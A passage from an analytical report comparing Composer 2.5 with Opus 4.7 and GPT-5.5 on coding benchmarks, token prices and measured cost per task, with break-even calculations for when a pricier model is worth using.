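The values in the right-hand column are close to the DeepSWE scores of Composer 2.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In this simple calculation, an agent that is 8 points less reliable than another on each requirement completes fewer than half as many tasks. Real requirements are neither equal nor independent, but the calculation shows how two models can have similar scores on ten-line bug fixes and very different scores on 668-line features.

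Vals AI's results offer a partial check because the company sorts the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, most of which are small repairs, by how long they would take a person. Composer 2.5 ran in Cursor CLI, while the competing models ran in mini-SWE-agent.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 87% | 90% | 92% |
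| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 52% | 64% | 50% |
| All, including three longer tasks | 500 | 79.6% | 82.0% | 82.6% |

Opus 4.7's lead is widest on tasks that take a person one to four hours, which fits the explanation based on task length. But that group has only 42 tasks, so the 12-point lead amounts to five tasks, and GPT-5.5 did no better there than Composer 2.5. A repair can also take a person hours because the bug is hard to find, even if the fix is short. DeepSWE requires a lot of new code, and Composer 2.5 may have the most trouble with that.

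Composer 2.5's weaker showing on CursorBench 4.0, which added long tasks, fits the length explanation too.

Task length probably contributes more than the lack of published answers to the gap between Composer 2.5 and its rivals, but having no answers to copy probably explains a good part of its drop from 47%. Testing it on both large and small new tasks without published answers would separate the two effects, but no outside evaluator has reported such a test.

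#### The improvement over Composer 2

At launch, Cursor described Composer 2.5 as better than Composer 2 at sustained work on long tasks. The DeepSWE results support this. Across 113 tasks with three attempts at each, Composer 2's score rounds to 0%, so it succeeded at most once in 339 attempts. Composer 2.5 succeeded about 54 times. This is stronger evidence of progress than the jump on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, because the DeepSWE tasks had no merged fix for Composer 2.5 to find.

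Despite its training, Composer 2.5 did not generally outscore other models of similar origin. Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's successor to the model that Composer 2.5 is built on, solved 17% of the DeepSWE tasks in Claude Code, another company's harness. Composer 2.5 scored well above Kimi K2.6 only on SWE-Atlas-QnA, where it got 31% and Kimi K2.6 got 16%.

### Other outside results

Across all 500 tasks in the Vals AI test, Composer 2.5 scored 2.4 points below Opus 4.7 and 3.0 below GPT-5.5. Each gap is about one standard error, so this is another near-tie on short repairs. The result is weaker evidence than the DeepSWE result because the tasks and their fixes have been public for years. Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models in September 2026 because the best ones had nearly reached the maximum score (Opus 5 solves 97% of the tasks).

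SWE-rebench avoids old tasks. Nebius' *SWE-rebench* describes it as a benchmark that keeps adding recent problems from open-source projects and compares their dates with each model's release, so that readers can see which results might be contaminated. Its results for Cursor predate Composer 2.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but they show how a similar comparison turned out one generation earlier. On 57 problems from February 2026, SWE-rebench (2026) recorded these scores:

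| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in SWE-rebench's own harness | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort, in SWE-rebench's own harness | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in SWE-rebench's own harness | 58.5% |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort, in Codex | 58.3% |
| Composer 2 in Cursor | 58.0% |

The three commercial products scored less than half a point apart. With 57 problems, each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the benchmark could detect only large differences between them. The products sometimes stopped to ask the user a question, and because nobody answers in an automated test, those attempts ended without any code. This may be why Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower in their own companies' products than in SWE-rebench's harness. SWE-rebench switched off web search in Claude Code and Codex but lists no such step for Cursor.

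Composer 2 tied with Codex running GPT-5.4 at medium effort on these recent but fairly small problems. On DeepSWE, the same combination of Codex and GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the tasks and Composer 2 solved none. Developers could infer almost nothing about how the two would do on long tasks from a tie on short ones, even fair and recent ones. The near-ties in Composer 2.5's launch table deserve the same caution.

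Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and competes with Cursor, has also published comparisons. Its benchmark FrontierCode grades code against a weighted list of criteria and gives a zero to any change that fails an essential one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. When Cognition released its own model, SWE-1.7, it published a chart of cost against performance that included Composer 2.5. In mekpro's discussion thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, a user called pants2 commented that the chart looked just like Cursor's, except that Composer 2.5 was in a completely different place. The user didn't suspect deceit, but thought each company probably draws its training data and its benchmark from its own customers' sessions, so each model does best on its maker's test. That explanation fits the concern about CursorBench, though it is an outsider's guess.

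### Developers' reports

Developers who have used Composer 2.5 describe a similar split between short and long work. Early reactions were enthusiastic. After a day of testing, one user on Product Hunt, a site for product launches, wrote that Opus and GPT-5.5 no longer seemed necessary.

Opinions in a programmers' forum that summer were more divided. One developer found Composer 2.5 very good for light, interactive work, where results come back for review within a few minutes, but noticeably worse on larger tasks. Another used it every day and turned to Claude only to plan something big or talk through ideas. A third thought it carried out other models' plans well but reasoned poorly about problems itself and wrote code that didn't fit the style of the surrounding files. The harshest critic had used both Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 extensively and thought it absurd to claim that they were close.

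These reports are weak evidence. People who post tend to have strong feelings, and a launch page attracts fans. The posters worked on different projects, rarely mentioned their effort settings and always knew which model they were using, so a low price or a famous name could bias their judgement. A day is also too short to find out whether code causes problems later.

The reports aren't fully independent of the benchmarks either. In the same forum discussion, one participant cited Composer 2.5's 16% on DeepSWE as a reason to doubt Cursor, and anyone who sees that score before trying the model may look for failures on long tasks. Several developers reported having an expensive model write the plan and Composer 2.5 write the code, a use that none of these benchmarks measures.

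## List prices per token

Composer 2.5 costs a tenth as much as Opus 4.7 only for fresh input and output on its standard variant. Most of the tokens coding agents use are cached input, which costs 2.5 times as much on Opus 4.7 as on the standard variant and the same as on the Fast variant, Cursor's default. With equal token counts, an example session of 35 requests would cost four times as much on Opus 4.7 as on the standard variant and 1.25 times as much as on Fast.

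### Fresh, cached and output prices

Each company sets separate prices for fresh input, cached input and output, which includes the model's reasoning. Anthropic also charges for writing text to the cache. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Cursor, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Fresh input | Cache write | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
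| Composer 2.5 standard | $0.50 | none listed | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | none listed | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $6.25 (five minutes) or $10.00 (one hour) | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | none listed | $0.50 | $30.00 |

The cache-write price replaces the fresh-input price, so sending Opus 4.7 a million new tokens and storing them for five minutes costs $6.25, not the $11.25 that the two prices add up to.

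The price ratios depend on the type of token.

| Comparison | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Composer 2.5 standard | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 to Composer 2.5 Fast | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.5 to Composer 2.5 standard | 10 | 2.5 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 to Composer 2.5 Fast | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |

The cached ratios are lower because Anthropic and OpenAI take 90% off the input price for cached text, while Cursor takes 60% off for standard and 83% off for Fast.

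At launch, Cursor compared Fast with the fast tiers of other leading models, which cost more. Opus 4.7's fast mode costs $30 for input, $3 for cached input and $150 for output. Composer 2.5 Fast is again a tenth of the price for fresh input and output, and a sixth for cached input. The comparison is reasonable for a developer who would otherwise pay extra for speed, but Opus 4.7's fast mode was a limited research preview, so its ordinary price is the better comparison for most customers.

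If a GPT-5.5 prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the whole session. Opus 4.7 has no such surcharge, and Composer 2.5 can't accept prompts that long.

### Why agents use so much cached input

A language model keeps no memory between requests, and a coding agent makes a new request at each step of its loop. Each request therefore has to repeat the instructions, the tool descriptions, the files read so far, the output of earlier commands and the model's own replies. Caching lets the provider reuse its earlier processing of that text, and the provider passes on some of the saving as a lower price.

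Suppose the first request in a session is 20,000 tokens long and each later one adds about 2,350. The 35th request is then 100,000 tokens long. The average length is 60,000, so the agent sends 35 × 60,000 = 2.1 million tokens in total. Only 100,000 of these are new, and the other 2 million are repeats that can come from the cache. If the model also writes 20,000 tokens, the session costs:

| Model | 2 million cached | 100,000 fresh | 20,000 output | Total |
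|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 standard | $0.40 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $1.60 |
| Opus 4.7, before cache-write charges | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.60 | $2.10 |

Without caching, the session would cost $1.10 on Composer 2.5 standard and $11.00 on Opus 4.7, still a tenfold gap. Caching lowers both costs, but it lowers the cost on Opus 4.7 more.

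The ratio for any session follows from the share of the standard variant's bill that goes on cached input. If that share is *s*, Opus 4.7 costs this many times as much:

2.5 × *s* + 10 × (1 − *s*)

In the example *s* is 0.8, so the ratio is 4. It can never fall below 2.5 or rise above 10.

The price ratio falls in longer sessions because the repeated text grows much faster than the new text. If the example session ran to 70 requests instead of 35, cached input would rise from 2 million tokens to 6.9 million. Output would double, and Opus 4.7 would cost 3.4 times as much as standard Composer 2.5 and 17% more than Fast. The gap would still be tenfold for a single short question with nothing in the cache.

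#### The cost of writing to the cache

Cache-write charges widen the gap a little. If the agent caches all 100,000 fresh tokens at the five-minute price, the session on Opus 4.7 costs about $2.13. At the one-hour price it costs $2.50, five times as much as on standard.

Pauses can cost more than the storage itself. Each time the agent reads from the cache, the five-minute period restarts, so the cache lasts as long as the agent keeps working. If the developer stops for ten minutes to review the code, the cache expires and the next request has to store the whole history again. For a history of 100,000 tokens, that costs about 63 cents instead of 5. One-hour storage would add about 38 cents to the session compared with five-minute storage, so it would pay for itself after one such pause near the end of the session.

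### Tokens are not equal amounts of text

These calculations assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, but models split text differently. A tokenizer, the program that splits the text, has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments. A long function name might be two tokens for one model and four for another. At the same price per token, the second model would cost twice as much to read that name.

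Anthropic kept Opus 4.6's prices of $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7 but changed the tokenizer, so the same text uses more tokens. At launch, Anthropic warned that it could use up to 1.35 times as many, and its pricing page now lists the typical increase as about 30%. In an example on that page, the definition of a text-editing tool, which an agent sends to the model as part of its input, takes up 745 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 974 on Opus 4.7, an increase of 31%. A file that costs $1.00 to send to Opus 4.6 would therefore cost about $1.30 to send to Opus 4.7.

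This doesn't necessarily make a whole task 30% more expensive, because a better model may need fewer steps. Anthropic reported that overall token use improved on its own coding test, but advised customers to measure the change on their own work.

Anthropic's figures compare two Claude models, so they don't show how Opus 4.7's token counts compare with Composer 2.5's. Composer 2.5 presumably uses the tokenizer of its base model, Kimi K2.5. If Opus 4.7 produced 30% more tokens than Composer 2.5 from the same text, the example session would cost $2.60 on Opus 4.7 instead of $2.00, or 5.2 times the cost on standard Composer 2.5 instead of 4 times. A direct comparison would require counting tokens in the same files with both tokenizers.

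Models also differ in how much they write. GPT-5.5's list price is double that of GPT-5.4, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reported a smaller rise in actual costs. The figures come from usage logs from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. When inputs exceeded 10,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's responses were 19 to 34% shorter than GPT-5.4's. The cost of a task therefore depends on both the list price and the number of tokens the model uses.

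### How customers paid in mid-2026

Cursor's customers used Composer 2.5 through plans that included some usage, and paid the list price only for usage beyond that. Until June 2025, Cursor had limited usage by the number of requests. It then switched to limits based on computing use because the hardest requests had come to cost ten times as much as simple ones, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison (2025) in *Cursor*. This change made token prices matter to subscribers too.

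When Composer 2.5 was new, individuals could buy Cursor's Pro plan for $20 a month, Pro+ for $60 or Ultra for $200. Each plan had one allowance for Cursor's own models and another for models from other companies. A Cursor employee said in the forum thread *Question about First-party models pool limits* that the second allowance was $20 on Pro, charged at API prices. That would pay for about ten of the example sessions on Opus 4.7, or about nine with cache-write charges. The employee said the allowance for Composer was larger on higher plans, but that Cursor doesn't publish exact multipliers.

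This makes it impossible to calculate what a subscriber effectively paid per token of Composer 2.5. Within the allowance, an extra session cost nothing.

#### Team plans

Cursor made the same change for its business customers in June. A $40-a-month standard seat had previously included a single $20 allowance for all models at API prices, according to a Cursor employee in *How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?*. That $20 would have bought 40 of the example sessions on standard Composer 2.5, about 12 on Fast or 10 on Opus 4.7.

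Cursor's *Improvements to Teams Pricing* (2026) announced a separate allowance for Composer and a $120 Premium seat with five times the usage. Cursor expected the Composer allowance on that seat to cover a month of heavy use for 99% of users. A Cursor employee described the change as more usage at the same price. A customer replied that nobody could compare the old and new plans without knowing the size of the allowances. That objection is fair, though a separate Composer allowance does stop expensive models from using it up.

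Teams also pay a surcharge for other companies' models. A copy of Cursor's June documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists it as $0.25 per million tokens, including cached ones. This adds 5% to Opus 4.7's $5 input price and 50% to its cached input price. On the 2.12 million tokens in the example session, the surcharge adds 53 cents, which brings Opus 4.7's cost to $2.53 before cache-write charges. Cursor's current documentation exempts Composer, so for teams the session costs about 5 times as much with Opus 4.7 as with standard Composer 2.5, and about 1.6 times as much as with Fast.

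#### Opus 4.7 outside Cursor

Developers could also use Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's API at list price or through a Claude subscription that included Claude Code. Subscribers to the individual Pro and Max plans paid a monthly fee for a limited amount of use, so their price per token depended on how much of that allowance they used.

Businesses were less protected from token prices. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes Claude Code seats at $20 per user per month, with no discount on API prices, and concludes that the cost now depends mainly on usage.

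Large companies often negotiate, so list prices may be a poor guide to their bills. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an IT consulting firm had paid Cursor about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million at renewal for the same usage, and the firm bargained it down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a renewal price about five times higher than the year before, and its chief digital officer said Claude Code offered a better deal. These prices covered whole contracts, not Composer 2.5 or Opus 4.7 alone, but they show that using a model with higher token prices doesn't always lead to a higher bill.

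### Price changes since the launch

Composer 2.5's list prices have stayed the same, but Cursor has changed its plans to favour its own models. In July it doubled the included usage of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 on most plans, with no end date. The increase did not apply to Claude or GPT models, according to the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage*. In August Cursor's documentation was changed to remove the promise of "at least $20" of usage of other companies' models, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

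On 12 October, Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXSI, combined Cursor, the chatbot Grok and paid features of the social network X in one subscription. In *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), the company promised at least twice as much coding usage with its own models as the comparable Cursor plans. New subscribers can use Opus and GPT models only on the $30 plan or a higher one, and they pay the API list price from the first request. Existing customers can keep their old plans, according to Cursor's *Pricing and plans*.

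The $8 plan runs Composer 2.5 with Fast switched off, so its subscribers use the cheaper standard variant without having to change a setting.

Anthropic kept the same prices for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, then cut them with Opus 5.5. Cached input fell the most, from $0.50 to $0.20, which is also the price for standard Composer 2.5. The table below applies current list prices to the example session, again assuming equal token counts and no cache-write charges. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from a newer version of Anthropic's *Pricing*.

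| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 standard | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.20 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $1.32 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $2.00 |
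| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2.00 |

Opus 5.5 would now cost less than Composer 2.5 Fast in this session, even with five-minute cache writes, which would bring its cost to $1.30. It also scored more than twice as high on CursorBench 4.0. Opus 5.5 uses the newer Anthropic tokenizer. If that tokenizer split the same text into 30% more tokens than Composer 2.5's, Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.69, nearly the same as Composer 2.5 Fast.

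Standard Composer 2.5 is still the cheapest model in the table, but Sonnet 5.5 costs only ten cents more. The price gap is larger for people on the new subscriptions, who can use Composer 2.5 from their weekly allowance but pay for every token of a Claude model.

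## Measured cost per task

On CursorBench 3.1, Opus 4.7 cost 13 times as much per task as Composer 2.5 when Opus ran at default effort, and 20 times as much when it ran at max. Artificial Analysis reported a gap of up to 59 times, but its cost figure for standard Composer 2.5 is probably too low by a factor of about four or more. Even after correcting for this, Composer 2.5 is much cheaper and is usually the better buy for short tasks. On long tasks, it fails far more often than Opus 4.7, which can be worth its price even if a failure costs only $30 to $45.

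### Cursor's measurements

To calculate cost per task, Cursor multiplies the tokens a model used on each CursorBench task by the model's list prices, including those for cached input and cache writes. It then averages the cost over all tasks, solved or not. The results for version 3.1 are below.

| Model and effort | Cost per task | Multiple of Composer 2.5's cost | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
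|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.55 | 1 | 15,152 | 37 |
| Opus 4.7, max | $11.02 | 20 | 62,989 | 96 |
| Opus 4.7, extra high (default) | $7.11 | 13 | 43,942 | 72 |
| Opus 4.7, high | $5.01 | 9.1 | 32,227 | 59 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | $2.93 | 5.3 | 19,193 | 41 |
| Opus 4.7, low | $1.87 | 3.4 | 13,164 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | $4.37 | 7.9 | 17,905 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5, high | $3.59 | 6.5 | 13,329 | 40 |
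| GPT-5.5, medium (default) | $2.22 | 4.0 | 9,065 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5, low | $1.19 | 2.2 | 4,923 | 24 |

The token counts are too small to include the text that an agent resends at every step, so they probably cover only what the model wrote. Even at the standard output price, Composer 2.5's 15,152 tokens would cost less than four cents. Most of its $0.55 cost per task must therefore have been for input.

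Opus 4.7's list price is ten times Composer 2.5's for output and 2.5 times for cached input, but the measured gap is 13 or 20 times because Opus 4.7 also did more work. At extra high effort it wrote 2.9 times as many tokens, which makes its output about 29 times as expensive. It also took nearly twice as many steps, and each step sends the whole history again. In the 35-request example session, doubling the number of requests multiplied cached input by about 3.4, which makes it about 8.5 times as expensive at 2.5 times the price. The overall cost ratio of 13 lies between 8.5 and 29.

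By contrast, GPT-5.5 at medium effort cost only four times as much per task as Composer 2.5, even though its input price is ten times as high. It generated fewer tokens and took slightly fewer steps.

#### Which variant cost $0.55

Cursor's table doesn't show whether Composer 2.5 ran as standard or Fast, but the $0.55 is almost certainly for standard. Composer 2 cost $0.56 in the same table, with 14,163 tokens and 40 steps. The two models' standard variants have the same prices, so similar use should cost about the same.

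Cursor's *Composer 2* lists Composer 2 Fast at $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, half the price of Composer 2.5 Fast. Vantage's *Cursor's Composer 2* gives its cached input price as $0.35, compared with $0.50 for Composer 2.5 Fast. If Cursor had used Fast prices for both models, Composer 2.5 would have cost roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as Composer 2.

With the same token use, Composer 2.5 Fast would have cost at least $1.50 per task. Opus 4.7 would then have cost at most seven times as much at max effort and at most five times as much at extra high. GPT-5.5 at medium effort would have cost at most 1.5 times as much. These ratios are more relevant than the table's for customers who left Fast on.

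#### Costs on version 3.2

The ratios also depend on the tasks. Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* uses CursorBench 3.2, on which Composer 2.5's cost fell to $0.44 per task. GPT-5.5's cost fell more, to $2.85 at extra high effort (6.5 times Composer 2.5's) and $1.51 at medium (3.4 times). The table doesn't include Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 at extra high effort cost $4.50, down from $6.14 on version 3.1.

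By then Composer 2.5 also had a cheaper competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna scored 57.7% at extra high effort for $0.23 per task and 61.1% at max effort for $0.39, while Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% for $0.44.

### Artificial Analysis' measurements

Artificial Analysis also prices each agent's token use at API rates. Its *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* explains that the calculation includes charges for cache writes, and discounts for cached input "where available". The company averages costs the same way it averages index scores.

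In May 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that standard Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 per task and Composer 2.5 Fast cost $0.44. Opus 4.7 at max effort in Claude Code cost $4.10, which is 59 times as much as standard and 9 times as much as Fast. GPT-5.5 at extra high effort in Codex cost $4.82, which is 69 times as much as standard and 11 times as much as Fast.

Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, gives token counts for many of the same agents on two pages, *Claude Code* and one about Cursor. Both pages reproduce the index's figures as of 9 June.

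| Model and effort | Harness | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 standard | Cursor CLI | $0.07 | 1.4 million | 9 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | Cursor CLI | $0.44 | 1.6 million | 7 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | Cursor CLI | $1.47 | 1.5 million | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | Cursor CLI | $1.61 | 1.5 million | 6 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | Claude Code | $1.24 | 1.7 million | 6 |
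| Opus 4.7, max | Claude Code | $4.14 | 5.7 million | 14 |

These counts are far higher than CursorBench's because they include cached input.

#### Why $0.07 is probably too low

The reported costs for Composer 2.5 are too low for its token counts. Cached input is its cheapest kind of token, at $0.20 per million on the standard variant. Even if all 1.4 million tokens in a task were cached, it would cost $0.28, four times the reported figure. The Fast variant has the same problem, since 1.6 million cached tokens at $0.50 per million would cost $0.80, not $0.44. A later price rise can't explain this, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gave the same cached prices in June.

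The figures for Opus 4.7 pass this test. At max effort, 5.7 million cached tokens would cost $2.85, which leaves $1.29 of the bill for cache writes, fresh input and output. The average is $0.73 per million tokens. *Auggie beats Claude Code on cost and quality*, published by Augment Code, which sells a competing agent, reports a similar average of $0.80 per million for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. About 97% of the tokens in that test were cache reads. Artificial Analysis' figures for standard Composer 2.5 give an average of $0.05 per million, a quarter of the price of that model's cheapest tokens.

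Artificial Analysis found that a task costs about six times as much on Composer 2.5 Fast as on standard Composer 2.5, and described this ratio as aligned with the sixfold difference in input and output prices. But agents use mostly cached input, for which Fast costs only 2.5 times as much, so a Fast task should cost three or four times as much as a standard one. The reported ratio makes sense only if the calculation left out cached input, which is the most likely explanation, or used the wrong price for it.

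Two other explanations fit less well:

- Artificial Analysis may have assumed a 90% discount on cached input, as Anthropic and OpenAI offer. Cached input on Fast would then cost $0.30 per million tokens, but 1.6 million of them would come to $0.48, which is already more than the reported total.
- The costs may be right and the token counts too high. Standard Composer 2.5 could then have used at most 350,000 tokens per task, less than a quarter of what Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used in the same harness at medium effort.

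None of this proves that Artificial Analysis omitted the cached input. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* mentions no exception for Composer 2.5. In November, the company changed how it calculates cost, and it now combines token counts with live measurements of how often each model reads from the cache. But its version history doesn't mention an error in the earlier figures.

If the cost figures left out cached input, including it brings the cost of Composer 2.5 to about $0.34 per task for standard and $1.20 for Fast. Opus 4.7 at max effort would then cost about 12 times as much as standard and 3.5 times as much as Fast.

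CursorBench gives a rough check on the $0.34 figure. At medium effort in Cursor's harness, Opus 4.7 cost twice as much per task on CursorBench as on Artificial Analysis' index, and GPT-5.5 cost 1.4 times as much. If Composer 2.5's costs differed by similar factors, its $0.55 on CursorBench would correspond to $0.28 to $0.40 on the index.

Others have used the low figure. Cursor's page for the model quotes Artificial Analysis' claim of a "~10-60x lower" cost. Amplifying used the $0.07 to estimate that $20 would pay for about 286 tasks with standard Composer 2.5, but at $0.28 or more per task it would pay for 71 at most. Cursor's page also quotes Ibragim Badertdinov, an engineer at Nebius, who said Composer 2.5 was around eight times cheaper than Claude Code and Codex. The quotation doesn't specify effort settings, but eight is closer to the corrected ratios than 60 is.

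### Running time

Artificial Analysis times only the agent's run, excluding environment setup and grading. Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task on Fast and 9.3 on standard. Opus 4.7 at max effort in Claude Code, which scored higher than Composer 2.5 on the May index, took about 14 minutes.

Composer 2.5 had no such speed advantage over Opus 4.7 at medium effort, which took 5.8 minutes in Claude Code and about 8 in Cursor CLI. GPT-5.5 at medium effort took 6.2 minutes in Cursor CLI. A developer who mainly wanted quick answers could therefore use any of the three models.

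Fast saves 2.6 minutes per task compared with standard. It adds about 86 cents per task by the corrected costs, or about $20 per hour saved. That is a good price for a developer who would otherwise be waiting, but a waste for an agent that runs overnight.

If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, waiting 14 minutes for Opus 4.7 costs about $23 and waiting 9.3 minutes for standard Composer 2.5 costs about $15.50. Both amounts are several times the token bill. They are upper limits, because many developers do something else while an agent works.

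### When the cheaper model is the better buy

A token bill leaves out the cost of failure. When an agent gets a task wrong, someone has to notice the mistake and fix it, and a mistake that reaches customers can cost much more. If *c* is the token bill for one attempt, *p* the chance of success and *H* the cost of a failure, the expected cost of a task is:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

A more expensive model is worth buying if the failures it prevents would cost more than the extra tokens. With *c*₁ and *p*₁ for the cheaper model and *c*₂ and *p*₂ for the more expensive one, this is true when *H* is greater than:

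(*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

On CursorBench 3.1, Opus 4.7 at max effort cost $10.47 more per task than Composer 2.5 and solved 1.6 percentage points more of the tasks. That works out to about $650 for each additional task solved ($10.47 / 0.016). If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, Opus 4.7 would be the better buy only if a failed task took up more than six and a half hours of that time. Opus 4.7 at extra high effort and GPT-5.5 at medium effort both cost more than Composer 2.5 and scored lower, so on these figures neither would ever be worth the extra money.

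The $650 threshold is very uncertain because Opus 4.7's 1.6-point lead could easily be due to chance. If its true lead were five points, the threshold would be about $210. If Opus 4.7 had no lead, no failure would be expensive enough to justify using it.

#### Longer tasks

The threshold falls quickly as the gap in success rates grows. The table below uses CursorBench 3.1 costs in every row but takes success rates from several tests. Only the two CursorBench rows take both from the same test. The other rows are illustrations, because nobody has published both figures for all these models on one set of long tasks.

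| Model and effort | Source of the success rates | Lead over Composer 2.5 | Failure cost above which it is the better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, max | CursorBench 3.1 | 1.6 points | $654 |
| Opus 4.7, max | SWE-Bench Multilingual, answers sealed off | 8.9 points | $118 |
| Opus 4.7, max | DeepSWE, both models run by Artificial Analysis | 24 points | $44 |
| Opus 4.7, max | DeepSWE, with Datacurve's score for Opus 4.7 | 38 points | $28 |
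| GPT-5.5, extra high | CursorBench 3.1 | 1.1 points | $347 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | DeepSWE, both models run by Artificial Analysis | 48 points | $8 |

The 24-point lead is a better basis than the 38-point one because a single tester measured both models. At $100 an hour, the $44 threshold pays for 26 minutes of work. Repairing or rewriting a failed feature of several hundred lines would often take longer, so Opus 4.7 would usually be the better buy for such tasks. GPT-5.5 would be better still, since it costs less and solves more of them.

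Long tasks probably cost more than CursorBench tasks, which would raise the thresholds. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 had a median cost of $5.80 per DeepSWE attempt, compared with its average of $4.37 per task on CursorBench. If costs tripled for both Opus 4.7 and Composer 2.5, the $44 threshold would rise to about $131. The conclusion for GPT-5.5 is safer because, even if Composer 2.5 were free, GPT-5.5's 48-point lead would justify spending $5.80 per attempt once a failure cost more than $12.

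Using Fast instead of standard barely changes the comparison with Opus 4.7. With Fast at $1.50 per task, the $654 threshold falls to about $595 and the $44 threshold to about $40.

#### Trying Composer 2.5 first

A developer can also try every task with Composer 2.5 first and pass only the failures to Opus 4.7. On the CursorBench figures, the average token bill per task would be $0.55 + 0.368 × $11.02, or about $4.61, less than half the cost of using Opus 4.7 for everything. If the developer catches every failure, the success rate should be at least as high as with Opus 4.7 alone.

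The drawback is the extra checking. Whenever Composer 2.5 fails, the developer has to check a second attempt as well. If each check costs *d*, trying Composer 2.5 first saves money only when *d* is less than:

(*p*₁ × *c*₂ − *c*₁) / (1 − *p*₁)

At Composer 2.5's 63.2% success rate on CursorBench, the limit on the cost of checking its work is about $17, or ten minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. At its 16% success rate on DeepSWE, assuming the same token bills, the limit drops to $1.44, or less than a minute. So trying Composer 2.5 first makes sense for short tasks that a developer can review quickly. For long tasks, it saves money only if automated tests can do nearly all the checking.
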